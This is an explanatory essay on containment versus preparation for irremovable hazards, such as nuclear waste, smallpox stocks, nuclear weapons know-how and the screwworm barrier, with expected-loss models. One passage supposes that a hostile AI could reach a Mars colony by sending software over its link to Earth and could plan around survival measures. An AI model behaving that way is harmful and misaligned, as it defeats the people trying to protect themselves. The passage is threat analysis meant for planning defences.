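# Containment or Preparation: Strategies for Hazards That Cannot Be Removed or Escaped

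## What makes a hazard impossible to remove or escape?

A hazard is anything that can do harm, such as a flooding river, a virus, a store of plutonium or a piece of software. People mostly deal with hazards by removing or avoiding them. When they can do neither, two strategies remain, containment and preparation. Containment confines an existing hazard or slows its spread without eliminating it, as dikes, quarantines and guarded vaults do. Preparation reduces the harm a hazard does once it is loose by blocking, absorbing or repairing the damage, as vaccines and raised houses do. Preparation builds resilience, a society's capacity to withstand harm, recover and adapt. Flood engineers and health officials have divided their money between containment and preparation for generations, and the people who build and regulate artificial intelligence (AI) now face a similar choice.

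The choice between containment and preparation arises only if a hazard has no exit, meaning people have no way to stop being exposed to it. An exit could be destroying the hazard, sending it somewhere it harms nobody, or moving out of its reach. Removal, in a strict sense, means destroying the hazard, including every copy and, where it matters, the ability to make it again. Anything less leaves something to contain, and containment can fail through accident, theft, independent reinvention or deliberate release.

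Public health has precise terms for degrees of removal. Dowdle's *The Principles of Disease Elimination and Eradication* ranks them, in ascending order, as control, elimination, eradication and extinction. The Carter Center, an American health charity, defines each term. Control makes a disease rarer, but the measures against it must continue. Elimination of infection reduces new infections to zero in one region. Eradication reduces them to zero worldwide, and the measures can stop. Extinction means that the agent no longer exists in nature or in any laboratory. Ganfyd's *Elimination and eradication of infectious diseases*, a page of a medical wiki, gives smallpox as the example of eradication and has no example of extinction. Removing a hazard requires slightly more than extinction if people can rebuild it from a description after the last specimen is gone.

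Removal needs some means of destroying the hazard. Where one exists, four questions settle most cases:

1. Can anyone find every copy? A hazard that stays put, or that shows itself, passes. One that copies silently fails, and an AI model that strangers have downloaded is about as bad a case as there is.
2. Can people remake it from what they know?
3. Does anyone depend on it? A river floods a town and also waters it.
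4. Does any holder want to keep it? One is enough, and a single holdout gives the others a reason to keep theirs.

When people say a hazard cannot be removed or escaped, they nearly always mean that doing so would cost more than anyone will pay or take too long. According to Works in Progress' *How the world wiped out smallpox for under two billion dollars*, most people thought eradication impossible until a few years before it happened, and the whole effort cost about as much, in today's money, as a dozen miles of American interstate. Radioactive waste does not need to be removed if people can wait long enough for it to decay.

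### Nuclear waste

High-level waste, the most radioactive residue of nuclear power, is hard to remove because nobody has a practical way to destroy it, even though it sits mostly in known places, nobody lives off it, and few people want it for its own sake. Knowing how to make more does not affect the waste that already exists. Its radioactivity takes hundreds of thousands of years to decay. Physicists can turn the long-lived elements into ones that decay sooner by separating them out and bombarding them with neutrons. IRSN's *International panorama of research on alternatives to geological disposal of high-level waste* (2019), a survey by the French radiation safety institute, found this work still divided between basic research and studies of whether it could run on an industrial scale.

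So governments tried sending the waste away, first into the sea. Between 1946 and 1982 fourteen countries dropped containers of radioactive waste into the Atlantic and the Pacific, choosing places where the water would dilute whatever escaped. In 1973 American researchers began studying the deep ocean floor as a place for high-level waste, expecting it to be cold, slow-moving and of little use to anyone. Their measurements showed that water moves between the bottom and the surface, so they turned to the mud underneath. An international programme tested heavy, pointed containers that fall through the water at about 30 metres a second and bury themselves. Mock versions sank more than 30 metres into the sediment, and the holes closed behind them.

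That result is fairly encouraging, and DOE's *Disposal Options*, a public page of the US Department of Energy, says that burial under the ocean floor could be viable. The work stopped because of funding and law. According to IRSN, the department, the programme's largest funder, withdrew in 1986 to concentrate on burial on land. Congress created an office for sub-seabed research a year later, according to NTI's *Risky Business*, a history from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, but by then the countries that had signed the London Convention on marine dumping had adopted a moratorium, and in 1993 they agreed on a ban. Nobody could rule out an accident on the way to the site. There was also an ethical objection that the high seas are a common heritage, yet some countries can reach them far more easily than others. Lawyers agree that a repository under the seabed is legal if a tunnel leads to it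 from land, but this is the same method as ordinary deep burial, only under the sea.

Sending nuclear waste into space appealed because it would be permanent. NASA studied the idea in the 1970s and early 1980s, but only for the concentrated residue left after reprocessing, since whole spent fuel weighs far too much. A 1978 study favoured the surface of the moon or an orbit around the sun. The packaging had to be extremely light yet survive a fall back through the atmosphere. NASA gave up because of the cost and the risk of a failed launch, and the loss of the shuttles Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003 ended later research. Cheaper rockets could weaken the cost objection, but the launch risk is harder to overcome, because a failure rate that satellite owners accept could be unacceptable for high-level waste.

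Hot waste placed in an ice sheet would melt its way down, and the water would refreeze above it. Glaciologists warned that salty pockets could corrode the steel very quickly and that the ice slides over its bed. No one could promise that the ice caps would outlast the waste, and the Antarctic Treaty of 1959 rules out the Antarctic ice in any case. Another proposal was to let a sinking ocean plate carry the waste into the Earth's mantle, but this would be too slow. Even off Peru and Chile, where the plate moves fast, it would carry the waste down only 350 to 400 metres in 10,000 years.

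The remaining option is deep burial, a form of containment that, unlike a warehouse, doesn't need people to look after it once it is closed. A storage building depends on what engineers call active safety, which means people must maintain, watch and eventually replace it. Burial provides passive safety because the container, the packing around it and the rock each slow the escape of radioactive material without human help. Nukewatch's *Bury it?* describes Finland's version as drums clad in copper and clay, placed in a granite vault 500 metres down and meant to last about 100,000 years. The article calls even this a temporary fix, which seems fair if the waste needs containing for several times as long. But the realistic alternative is institutions that have to keep working for the same period, and no institution has lasted anywhere near that long. The US National Academies treat the open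 questions as how and when to move spent fuel, and where to put it.

French law requires a repository to stay reversible for at least a hundred years, so that later generations can retrieve the waste if they find something better to do with it. This keeps removal possible but delays the point at which the rock alone contains the waste.

### Smallpox

Smallpox killed about 300 million people in the twentieth century, and in May 1980 the World Health Assembly, the governing body of the World Health Organization (WHO), declared the world free of it. The virus was unusually easy to find. Infobae's *Viruela* (2026) points out that the infection had no symptomless form, so every case was visible. Symptoms took 7 to 17 days to appear, and patients became infectious only once the fever started, according to WHO. The virus also met one of Dowdle's indicators that a disease can be eradicated, because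 it could not complete its life cycle without humans.

These facts made it possible to use ring vaccination, which was cheaper than vaccinating whole populations. Health workers found a patient, vaccinated everyone who had been in contact with that patient, and then vaccinated the people around those contacts, so that the virus ran out of hosts. Toward the end, the campaign asked children to report people with symptoms and paid cash for news of the last cases. Ring vaccination would not have contained a disease with silent carriers, because health workers would have missed people who spread it without symptoms.

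Politics was the harder part of eradicating smallpox. When WHO's director general proposed a smallpox programme in 1953, most delegates objected that the disease was a regional problem and that failure would damage the organisation. In 1955 WHO launched a campaign against malaria instead, partly because spraying insecticide looked simpler than vaccinating people in the world's poorest places, but malaria persists. WHO began a smallpox campaign in 1959, which failed for lack of money and commitment, and a second in 1967, which eradicated the disease. Works in Progress estimates that the United States alone was then spending about $150 million a year, or roughly a billion dollars in today's money, on routine vaccination and border controls. On those figures, eradicating smallpox worldwide cost less than the United States spent on these precautions in two years. Experts misjudged both diseases,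 which is a reason to be somewhat cautious about any list of hazards that cannot be removed.

Smallpox has been eradicated, but the virus is still kept in freezers at two official repositories, one in the United States and one in Russia. WHO first planned to destroy these stocks in 1993. *WHO punts on smallpox*, in The Scientist, attributes the delay to pressure from the United States and other developed countries, which wanted the virus for research in case the disease came back. In 1996 the member states agreed to destroy the stocks in June 1999, but that date also passed. In spring 2026 a WHO team inspected the American repository and found nothing that needed immediate correction. The obstacle here is that the holders want to keep the virus, and two of them have been enough to block its destruction for more than thirty years.

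Destroying the known smallpox stocks might not remove the hazard. *6 forgotten smallpox samples have been found in a US lab* (Asher, 2026) describes vials that were in nobody's inventory, and no one knows how many more there are. The virus's genetic sequence is also on record, and WHO's *Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research* lists overseeing the sequencing among the committee's tasks. Gavi's *Can an ancient virus be brought back to life?* notes that recreating the virus from such a record would take deliberate laboratory work, so it will not happen by accident. Both sides of the argument over the stocks can use this possibility. If someone could rebuild the virus, destroying the samples would provide less safety, and there would be more reason to keep testing vaccines and treatments against the live virus. But every vial is also one more possible source of a leak into a population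 that has mostly stopped vaccinating.

### Could nuclear weapons be uninvented?

*Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) challenges the usual view that removing nuclear weapons is hopeless because they could be remade. On that view, the knowledge would remain even if states dismantled every warhead; in the words of one group of American scholars, "the atomic fire cannot be extinguished." The paper's argument matters for any hazard that consists partly of know-how.

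The argument that nuclear weapons could be uninvented rests on a distinction between explicit and tacit knowledge. Explicit knowledge can be recorded in words, equations or files, and once it has spread widely, only a social catastrophe could erase it. Tacit knowledge is the kind people have when they can ride a bicycle but cannot explain how. It passes from person to person through practice, and it dies out if a generation stops practising. People who want it back cannot get it from documents, and relearning it may be no easier than learning it the first time. If weapons design depends on such knowledge, then after a long enough pause, perhaps two generations, people would have to reinvent the bomb even though they still had the textbooks.

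The evidence that building nuclear weapons depends on human skill and judgement comes partly from history. The physicist Eugene Wigner advised a colleague against joining the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos because designing the bomb would be too easy, but the laboratory ended up with several thousand staff. The spy Klaus Fuchs then gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the American design. Mackenzie and Spinardi stress in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, their summary for newspaper readers, that Soviet physicists trying simply to copy the design still needed four years, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to invent it. Britain also took longer than the Americans, although its scientists had worked on the original. The other evidence comes from interviews with nearly fifty current and former staff of the American weapons laboratories,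 in which designers insisted that their computer programs could not replace human judgement.

Both bodies of evidence have weaknesses. The Soviet effort included producing plutonium in a country wrecked by war, as the two authors acknowledge, so the four years do not measure the difficulty of design alone. The designers also had some reason to call their own judgement irreplaceable, because their laboratories faced cuts and a ban on testing. Still, the slow copying is hard to explain if the drawings were all that mattered.

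The main objection is that rebuilding nuclear weapons would be much easier than inventing them. MacKenzie grants most of this objection in the version published in his book *Knowing Machines*. Anyone who tried again would know that a bomb can work, which the builders of the first one did not. Some of the missing skill survives in civilian nuclear power and in other military work, and a cruder weapon might need less skill. On this view, a long pause would destroy the ability to maintain a modern arsenal, but the ability to make a terrible weapon would return fairly soon.

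The objection seems right about removal. If the Soviet case is any guide, fifty years of abstention might give a determined state's rivals a few years of warning. But MacKenzie claims something close to that, comparing the need for tacit knowledge to friction in a physical system, which slows things down and may steady them. In a world with open borders and good intelligence agencies, other states might detect a rebuilding effort before it succeeded. American intelligence did follow South Africa's small, secret programme in reasonable detail. So it matters how long people would take to remake a hazard and whether anyone would notice, as well as whether they could do it.

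For now, a more basic obstacle to the argument is that the states with nuclear weapons want them. MacKenzie accepts that loss of skill would have to be combined with control over plutonium and enriched uranium, and with a change in what governments think their security requires. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, takes this further and treats disarmament as the unmaking of a complex of materials, skills, institutions and meanings, and irreversibility as a matter of degree.

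### Leaving

When people can neither destroy a hazard nor send it away, they can sometimes move. Villagers on the Japanese coast who settle above the old stones that mark past tsunamis escape the hazard completely and cheaply, because the water does not reach them there. Global hazards leave no such safe place, so people have proposed refuges, either sealed communities on Earth or settlements on other planets, that would keep some people alive while everyone else faced the disaster.

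Nick D and Rob S (2019) began *Should We Colonize Space To Mitigate X-Risk?* on opposite sides of the choice between a sealed community on Earth and a colony on Mars, and reached agreement while writing it. A sealed community on Earth could wait out a pandemic, a nuclear or volcanic winter, or extreme climate change. A colony on Mars would add protection against asteroid strikes and direct nuclear attack. The voyage there would also serve as a quarantine, because it takes at least six months and a passenger who boarded with smallpox would fall ill within the first three weeks.

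The extra protection is expensive. The two estimated that a building on Earth for 4,000 families would cost about $250,000 per family, or $1 billion in all. They scaled down Elon Musk's estimates for a Martian city to the same number of people and got $1.6 billion to $160 billion for transport alone. Both figures are rough, and the first understates the cost of a bunker because it is based on the price of an office block. A structure that had to survive an asteroid winter would need much of what a Martian one needs. Reliability probably matters more than cost. In Biosphere 2, a sealed greenhouse in Arizona where eight people lived for two years from 1991, bacteria in the rich soil used up oxygen until its share of the air had fallen from 20.9 percent to 14.5 percent. The crew had trouble climbing stairs and doing simple sums, and staff outside pumped in more oxygen, which nobody would have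 been there to do on Mars. The partner who had argued for space conceded that refuges on Earth should come first.

A refuge also lets only the people inside it escape. The billions outside remain just as exposed, but the refuge protects the survival of the species. *The goodness of being multi-planetary*, a post on the Oxford philosophy blog Practical Ethics, defends settling other planets on that ground, since a disaster that destroyed one world would no longer end humanity. It also concedes that some risks would reach both worlds.

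Suppose that each of two worlds has a one in ten chance of being lost in a given century, and that the two chances are independent. The chance of losing both in the same century is then one in a hundred. Now add a hazard with a one in twenty chance of destroying both together. The total risk of losing every world would be 14.5 percent with one world and just under 6 percent with two. Five points of that remaining risk come from the joint hazard, and a third or a tenth planet would not reduce them.

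The sources disagree about whether hostile AI is joint in this sense. Nick D and Rob S name rogue AI and "grey goo", an imagined swarm of self-copying machines that consumes everything around it, as the two disasters that a space colony might survive but a refuge on Earth would not. The Practical Ethics post predicts that a malevolent AI would attack both worlds. The second view is more convincing for AI. Grey goo spreads blindly, like a virus or fallout, so empty space is a good barrier against it. A hostile AI that can plan could take over a spacecraft to reach the colony, but it probably wouldn't need to, because it could send software over the link the colony uses to get advice from Earth. A signal delay of about fifteen minutes would make conversation awkward but wouldn't prevent a file transfer. The colonists could switch off the link, but they would then lose Earth's advice in emergencies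 such as a falling oxygen supply.

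## How should effort be divided between containment and preparation?

The simplest way to compare containment and preparation is by expected loss, the chance that the hazard gets loose multiplied by the damage it then does. Containment mostly lowers the chance, and preparation mostly lowers the damage.

The economists Isaac Ehrlich and Gary Becker drew this distinction in 1972. They called spending that makes a loss less likely "self-protection" and spending that makes it smaller "self-insurance". A burglar alarm is an example of the first, and keeping copies of family photographs at a friend's house is an example of the second. Both differ from buying an insurance policy, which compensates the victim of a fire without making the fire less likely or smaller. *Prevention and Precaution* (Courbage, Peter and colleagues, 2025) still uses both terms and treats them as the two branches of prevention.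 *National Adversity* (Ihori and McGuire, 2008) applies them to whole countries, which have to protect and insure themselves because they can rarely buy cover against a war or an epidemic.

Containment and preparation correspond closely, but not exactly, to lowering the chance of a loss and reducing its size. A quarantine that begins after an outbreak is containment because it slows the spread, but it reduces the size of the loss. Vaccinating a population in advance is preparation, though it also makes an outbreak less likely to take hold. For most purposes, these overlaps matter little as long as analysts count each effect only once.

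### A worked example

Suppose a laboratory holds a dangerous virus that has a 5 percent chance of leaking each year. The chance of no leak in twenty years is 0.95^20, or about 36 percent, so the chance of a leak is about 64 percent. If a leak does 100 units of damage, the expected loss is about 64 units.

Better locks and stricter rules could halve the yearly chance of a leak to 2.5 percent. The chance over the twenty years would then fall to 40 percent, and the expected loss to 40. That is more than half the original expected loss of 64, because halving the yearly chance cuts the twenty-year chance by less than half. The government could instead buy vaccines and hospital beds that reduce the damage from 100 to 30. The virus would be as likely to leak as it was originally, but the expected loss would fall to 19. Doing both would bring it down to 12.

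Preparation does better in this comparison because it is assumed to reduce the damage to 30. If the vaccines work badly and the damage falls only to 90, preparation leaves an expected loss of 58 and containment is clearly better. The two strategies are equal when preparation reduces the damage to about 62. There is therefore little general case for either one. The choice depends on how much damage preparation would avert, and for a hazard that has never escaped, that estimate is often a guess.

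Containment and preparation compete for money because each leaves less loss for the other to prevent. In the example, preparation saves 45 units if containment is poor but only 28 if it is good. Better containment saves 24 units in an unprepared country and 7 in a prepared one. A finance ministry that has just paid for a safer laboratory therefore has a defensible reason to turn down a request for vaccines.

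### How delay changes the answer

The calculations so far assume that the vaccines are ready on the first day. If they instead take ten years to develop and protect nobody until then, there is a 40 percent chance that the virus leaks before they are ready. Better containment that halves the yearly chance of a leak lowers this to 22 percent. The table gives the expected loss with and without the delay. Its last column also includes leaks after the first twenty years.

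| | Preparation ready at once, 20 years | Preparation takes 10 years, 20 years | Preparation takes 10 years, no time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 64 | 64 | 100 |
| Better containment | 40 | 40 | 100 |
| Preparation | 19 | 47 | 58 |
| Both | 12 | 28 | 46 |

The delay reverses the ranking. Preparation that averts 70 percent of the damage does worse than a fairly modest improvement in containment, because so many of the possible leaks happen before the preparation is ready.

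The last column matters more for a hazard that nobody can remove. A twenty-year limit makes sense if the laboratory will destroy its samples after twenty years. Otherwise, a leak will eventually happen at any constant yearly chance, and better containment only raises the average wait from 20 years to 40. If nothing else changes in the meantime, the leak still causes the same 100 units of damage. By this measure, containment alone is worth nothing, although the delay arguably benefits people who live out their lives during the extra twenty years.

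Once someone is also preparing, better containment is worth 12 units, because it makes the leak more likely to come after the vaccines do. So the two strategies compete for this year's budget but help each other over a longer period. Preparation is one of the things that make the delay from containment valuable. In AI, the comparable period is the adaptation buffer, the time between a dangerous capability's first appearance in a leading model and its wide availability.

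Delay can be valuable even without preparation. Radioactive waste grows less dangerous as it decays, so postponing a leak reduces the harm even if nobody does anything else. Researchers may also find a way to destroy a hazard that cannot be removed today. But if a hazard keeps its strength and no one is working on a remedy or a defence, containment seems only to leave the problem to somebody else.

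The yearly chance of a leak may also rise as buildings age, guards grow careless, and more people learn how to make the hazard themselves. If the chance starts at 5 percent and rises by one percentage point a year, the virus has a 63 percent chance of leaking within ten years, compared with 40 percent if the yearly chance stays at 5. Halving each year's chance lowers the 63 percent to 39, so containment still helps, but improving it delays a leak by less the longer people wait. Halving a constant yearly chance of 5 percent adds twenty years to the average wait for a leak, while halving one of 20 percent adds only five. This is a reason to improve containment early and to start the slow parts of preparation at the same time.

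### Dikes and stockpiles

Containment can also make preparation easier. Ihori and McGuire imagine an island where every flood does the same damage and the islanders can save food in dry years to have 100 pounds ready for each flood. Without dikes, a flood comes every other year, so they must save all 100 pounds in the one dry year between floods. With six-foot dikes, a flood comes every sixth year, so they save 20 pounds in each of five dry years. With fifteen-foot dikes, a flood comes every eleventh year, so they save 10 pounds in each of ten.

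When one agency builds the dikes and another runs the stockpile, the first can misjudge what the dikes are worth. Suppose the island loses 100 units in a flood, and the stockpiling agency keeps consumption equal in wet and dry years. Spreading the losses evenly means giving up 50 units every year without dikes, but only about 17 with six-foot dikes. The dikes are therefore worth about 33 units a year, less the cost of building them. But that entire benefit appears in the stockpiling agency's accounts. The official in charge of the dikes sees only that people are no worse off in a flood year than in a dry one, and concludes that there is no point in preventing floods.

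Ihori and McGuire call this self-inflicted moral hazard. Moral hazard normally means that people with insurance take more risks because someone else will pay, but here the country bears the losses from its own carelessness. In their model, an agency that ignores how dikes affect the cost of stockpiling builds no dikes, even when each extra unit of stockpile costs more than the last. They conclude that governments tend to focus too much on cushioning the losses from disasters and too little on making disasters less likely.

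This result about incentives comes from a model in which officials overlook a fairly visible effect, so real governments probably make a milder version of the mistake. They can also make the opposite mistake, since people who feel safe behind a dike may stop preparing for floods. Governments can remedy both in much the same way, by having one body consider the two budgets together.

Countries face a similar problem when two allies each benefit from what the other spends on safety, because each has a reason to let the other pay. Ihori and McGuire find that this tends to lead to one of two extremes. In one, a single country pays for both protection and insurance and is no better off than it would be alone, while its ally benefits without paying. In the other, each country specialises in one of the two, and both gain. The model assumes that both kinds of spending benefit both countries, which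 seems more accurate for containment than for preparation. A secure laboratory protects every country that an escaped virus could reach, whereas a vaccine stockpile mostly protects the country that owns it. A government thinking only of its own citizens would therefore tend to spend too little on containment, even if its officials made no mistakes in their calculations.

Containment and preparation also differ in their worst outcomes, even when they reduce expected loss equally. Suppose a town has 200 million dollars and faces a 60 percent chance of a flood that would cost 150 million. If it does nothing, it will have 110 million on average and 50 million if the flood comes. For 30 million, it can either build a dike that lowers the chance of a flood to 40 percent or raise its houses so that a flood costs only 100 million. Either option leaves the average at 110 million. But if the flood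 comes anyway, a town that built the dike loses the full 150 million on top of the 30 million it spent, leaving it with 20 million, while a town that raised its houses has 70 million left.

A town that cares most about its worst case should therefore lean toward preparation, other things equal, even though keeping the water out sounds more cautious. The effect is large only when the defence costs a lot relative to the town's wealth, so it hardly matters to a rich country deciding whether to buy a better freezer lock.

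### How much people need to know

In the laboratory example, the yearly chance of a leak was known to be 5 percent. In practice, people may agree on how bad an event would be and still argue about how likely it is, as Lodge observes in *The Public Management of Risk*.

Suppose half the experts put the yearly chance of a leak at 1 percent and the other half put it at 9 percent. Halving the yearly chance would cut the chance of a leak over twenty years by nearly half if the first group is right, and by less than a third if the second is. Vaccines that are ready in time and work as expected cut the expected loss by 70 percent in either case. The government can judge how well the vaccines will do without settling the argument about leaks, though it would still need a rough leak rate to decide whether they are worth the price. This favours preparation a little when probabilities are in doubt.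 But preparation also requires knowledge, such as which virus a vaccine must target to be of any use.

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky based a general theory of safety on what people can and cannot know. His *Anticipation Versus Resilience* (1988) defined anticipation as a central authority's attempt to predict dangers and prevent them before they do damage, and resilience as the capacity to cope with unexpected dangers once they have appeared and to learn from them. Banning a drug in case it proves harmful is anticipation, while a pharmaceutical industry that can invent drugs for new diseases is a source of resilience.

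Wildavsky's categories of anticipation and resilience do not match containment and preparation. A dike is containment and a stockpile of smallpox vaccine is preparation, but both are anticipation, since someone had to foresee smallpox just as someone had to foresee the flood. Wildavsky uses "resilience" for the more general kind of preparation. *Risk and Safety*, an encyclopedia article he wrote with Adam Wildavsky, describes it as a store of resources, such as wealth, knowledge, energy, communications and competent organisations, that people can use for almost any purpose.

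Wildavsky accepts that anticipation is the better strategy, but only when people know what danger is coming, when it will come, how to stop it and how much to do about it, and then act on that knowledge. In *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise*, the sociologist James Short (1990) reports that Wildavsky prefers anticipation when people can predict a change well and know what to do about it. If only one of these conditions holds, Wildavsky still recommends more resilience and less anticipation, because a misdirected precaution can do more harm than good and can deprive people of the benefits of whatever it blocks.

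Two of his premises support this. One is that the same objects bring both safety and harm, so banning a risky drug also keeps it from the patients it would have cured. The other is that a system stays safe only if its parts take risks and sometimes fail. When a firm goes bankrupt, for example, its competitors learn what to avoid, and they lose that lesson if the government rescues every firm.

Wildavsky's case is strongest for hazards that nobody has identified yet and weaker for one that already exists in a known place. Containing a known hazard doesn't require predicting when it might get out, because the safeguards are always in place. The keepers of the last official smallpox stocks know what the virus does and have a fairly good idea of how to hold it, so they can easily meet most of the conditions. The conditions are much harder to meet for a new technology whose dangers people are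 still discovering.

Short agrees with Wildavsky about biotechnology, where he thinks research had already spread too far for policy to do much except demand responsible behaviour and cope with the results. But he objects to Wildavsky's general theory. Wildavsky argues that society keeps getting safer while new hazards keep appearing, so new things must bring more safety than danger. Short replies that many of these "new" hazards are old ones that scientists have only recently discovered, often through the kind of public health monitoring that an active government pays for in advance. On this view, some of the success that Wildavsky credits to resilience came from anticipation. Short also objects that Wildavsky adds up benefits and harms without considering who gets which, even though the people who suffer from an error may gain very little from the lesson.

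Shortly after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, Wildavsky (1979) wrote in *Trial Without Error* that the choice is a matter of balance, and that relying on resilience alone would overload people's ability to respond. He favored guarding against only the most likely or most dangerous evils and dealing with the rest as they came. He also warned that guarding against everything uses up the resources people need when something unexpected happens. The laboratory example involved the same competition for money, but Wildavsky's point is more general, because the money spent on false alarms could have helped against any hazard.

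*Trial Without Error* applies this to energy. Wildavsky wanted a country to use many sources, so that it could manage if any one failed, and said he would limit nuclear power if it threatened to dominate. Diversifying the supply takes much less foresight than predicting which source will fail. It is also one of the cheaper kinds of resilience, because the power stations produce electricity whether or not a disaster comes.

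### Losses that nobody recovers from

Resilience depends on people being able to recover, which some losses make impossible. In *The Prophylactic Presidency*, Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) consider the case where a slight error could spread through a whole system and cause a catastrophe. They write that we would then have to anticipate the difficulties from which we could not recover. But they also recognize that the disasters people can imagine are potentially limitless, and that a society could exhaust itself preparing for evils that never arrive.

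Expected loss is a poor measure when a loss could be unrecoverable, because it equates a 1 percent chance of losing everything with a certain loss of 1 percent. A country that loses 1 percent of its wealth can earn it back within a few years, but one that loses everything cannot recover. One response is to count the worst outcomes as losses far greater than 100 percent. Another is to set aside the size of the damage and estimate only the probability of an unrecoverable outcome.

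Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (2020), take the second approach and distinguish three layers of defence. Prevention keeps a catastrophe from starting, response keeps it from becoming global, and resilience keeps a global catastrophe from ending in extinction. Their "resilience" is narrower than usual because it covers only the last stage. For an existing hazard, containment before a leak is prevention, and quarantine after a leak is response. Much preparation is also response, because that layer includes measures people take in advance to limit the damage.

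To cause extinction a hazard has to get through all three layers, so the probabilities multiply:

*p* = *c* × *g* × *e*

Here *c* is the chance that the hazard causes a catastrophe, *g* is the chance that a catastrophe becomes global, and *e* is the chance that a global catastrophe causes extinction. If *c* is 20 percent, *g* is 50 percent and *e* is 10 percent, the risk of extinction is 1 percent. Taking ten percentage points off *c* halves that risk, while taking ten points off *g* lowers it only to 0.8 percent. But cutting any of the factors by the same proportion lowers the risk by the same amount. The three researchers therefore advise planners to ask which factor they can halve the most times with the money they have.

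The same advice applies to the laboratory. Expected loss is also a product, so the next dollar should go to the layer where it buys the largest proportional cut. That layer usually changes as spending grows, because the first measures in any layer tend to be the cheapest. This is the argument for defence in depth, meaning substantial spending on all three layers, but it holds only when the budget is fairly large. A small budget may run out before the best layer changes, and dividing it equally would then waste some of it.

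Sometimes spending on one layer achieves very little. If a large asteroid hits the Earth, the catastrophe is global almost at once, so *g* is close to 100 percent and money can hardly change it. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues would spend on detecting and deflecting asteroids and on securing food supplies, but not on the middle layer. An epidemic grows in many small steps, and each is a chance to intervene. They advise watching for the first cases and keeping plans ready to use, since early action against something that grows exponentially can achieve far more than late action. They add that slowing the spread is also effective if other measures can eventually stop the disease or undo the damage. That condition is why containment without preparation was worth nothing in the last column of the table.

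The formula's results depend on people's estimates, which can be wrong if they treat the layers as independent. During the July 2007 floods in England, Lodge notes, flood barriers were widely available, but some never reached the places that needed them because water had covered the access roads. In a London blackout in 2003, some hospitals had emergency generators but had stored no diesel to run them. Anyone estimating the damage beforehand would have counted those barriers and generators in full. The formula depends on how well a layer works after the one before it has failed, which may be much worse than how well it works in a drill.

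Measures in one layer can also weaken another. Travel restrictions during a pandemic slow the disease, but Cotton-Barratt and colleagues point out that they could slow research on a treatment too. They leave such interactions out of their formula. They add that the restrictions might incidentally make an attack harder to carry out, so a measure in one layer can also strengthen another.

### Opponents who adapt

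Unlike a virus that escapes from a freezer, a thief, a hostile state or a hostile AI can choose when to act, so the chance of a leak and the damage it does can no longer be treated as separate numbers. An attacker who knows that a country has a vaccine against one strain can look for another. In the laboratory example, that could raise the damage from 30 units back to 90. Preparation would then leave an expected loss of 58 and do worse than containment, after looking more than twice as good. Someone who wants to steal the virus can similarly study the guards, so a 5 percent chance that planners estimated from past accidents is a poor guide to the risk of theft.

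Cotton-Barratt and colleagues use the term "agency risk" for threats from an actor, human or not, who is deliberately trying to reach everybody. Such an actor may anticipate and respond to people's survival plans, which makes the last layer of defence easier to get through.

Attackers can plan around preparations they know about. This is a reason to put more weight on containment when people want to use the hazard as a weapon, and to keep some preparations secret. But a hospital can't rehearse a plan it has never seen. Broad preparations are harder to plan around than specific ones, so they have less need of secrecy. An attacker can design a pathogen to evade a particular vaccine, but would find it much harder to design one that gets around clean indoor air or a factory that can produce a new vaccine within weeks.

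## What happened with other hazards that could not be removed?

Calculations about leaks and delays assume that people keep up a strategy once they have chosen it. Two worries about this come up in most arguments over containment and preparation. People who trust their containment may stop preparing, and people who feel prepared may lose the will to contain. Evidence on both comes from a parasitic fly, a virus and the rivers of the United States. Analysts keep returning to these cases mostly because something went badly wrong in them, so the cases are better evidence of how neglect happens than of how often it does.

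### The screwworm barrier

The New World screwworm is a fly whose larvae eat the flesh of living animals. The female lays her eggs in a wound, which can be as small as a tick bite, and an untreated animal may die within two weeks. American entomologists found a way to control the fly by releasing sterile males. Females generally mate only once, so one that mates with a sterile male leaves no offspring. Factories rear the flies by the million and sterilise them with gamma radiation, and aircraft drop them over infested areas. If the sterile males outnumber the wild ones for long enough, the population dies out.

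The United States declared itself free of the screwworm fly in 1966, but it recorded 95,000 cases in 1972, according to The Daily Beast's *Flesh-Eating Parasite Cases Triple in Terrifying Surge*. The American and Mexican governments then agreed to drive the fly south together. The Congressional Research Service's *New World Screwworm* (2025) describes how they pushed it back from the US border to the narrowest part of Mexico, and eventually to the Darién Gap, the jungle between Panama and Colombia. The campaign stopped there, and the fly still lives across much of South America, so in public health terms it was eliminated from North America but not eradicated. Keeping North America free of the fly required continually releasing sterile flies over the Darién.

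The barrier was cheap. A plant that opened in Panama in 2006 made 20 million flies a week for it. The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) paid 90 percent of the costs through its animal and plant health service, APHIS, which spent about $20 million a year from 2012. APHIS estimates that the programme saved the American cattle industry $2.3 billion a year. An agency may overstate the value of its own work, but even a tenth of that figure would be more than ten times what the barrier cost. Panama had about 25 cases in a typical year.

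In 2022 inspectors found 621 cases in the barrier zone, the most since 2006. The joint American and Panamanian commission that runs the plant raised production to 24 million flies a week, and monthly cases fell 30 percent between August and September. But officials in Darién were dealing with about 800 cases by late February 2023, and Panama ended the year with more than 6,500.

According to APHIS, the plant made 20 million pupae a week and could make 100 million in an outbreak. But Reuters' *How the US was left exposed to the flesh-eating screwworm* (2026) reports that the commission decided in April 2023 to raise production to 100 million and took 19 months, until November 2024, to reach it. Mexico confirmed its first case that month, and by then officials knew that 100 million was too few. The London hospitals that had generators but no diesel made a similar mistake on a smaller scale.

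The New World screwworm fly reached Costa Rica by mid-2023, Nicaragua by March 2024 and Texas, in a three-week-old calf, on 3 June 2026. By the end of October 2026, Central America and Mexico had reported more than 209,400 cases in animals and 2,850 in people, according to CDC's *New World Screwworm Outbreak*. The American count is still small. KEDT's *Screwworm cases surpass 190 in U.S. as November infestations surge* (2026) reports 191 infestations across Texas, New Mexico and Arizona by 29 November, 104 of them in November.

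For much of the summer the American response had seemed to be working, with four new infestations in August and three in September. Texas Public Radio's *New World screwworm spreads across Southwest* (2026) quotes Sonja Swiger, an entomologist at Texas A&M, who attributes the lull to weather too hot and dry for the fly. A few quiet months may therefore reflect the weather rather than successful containment.

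#### Why the barrier failed

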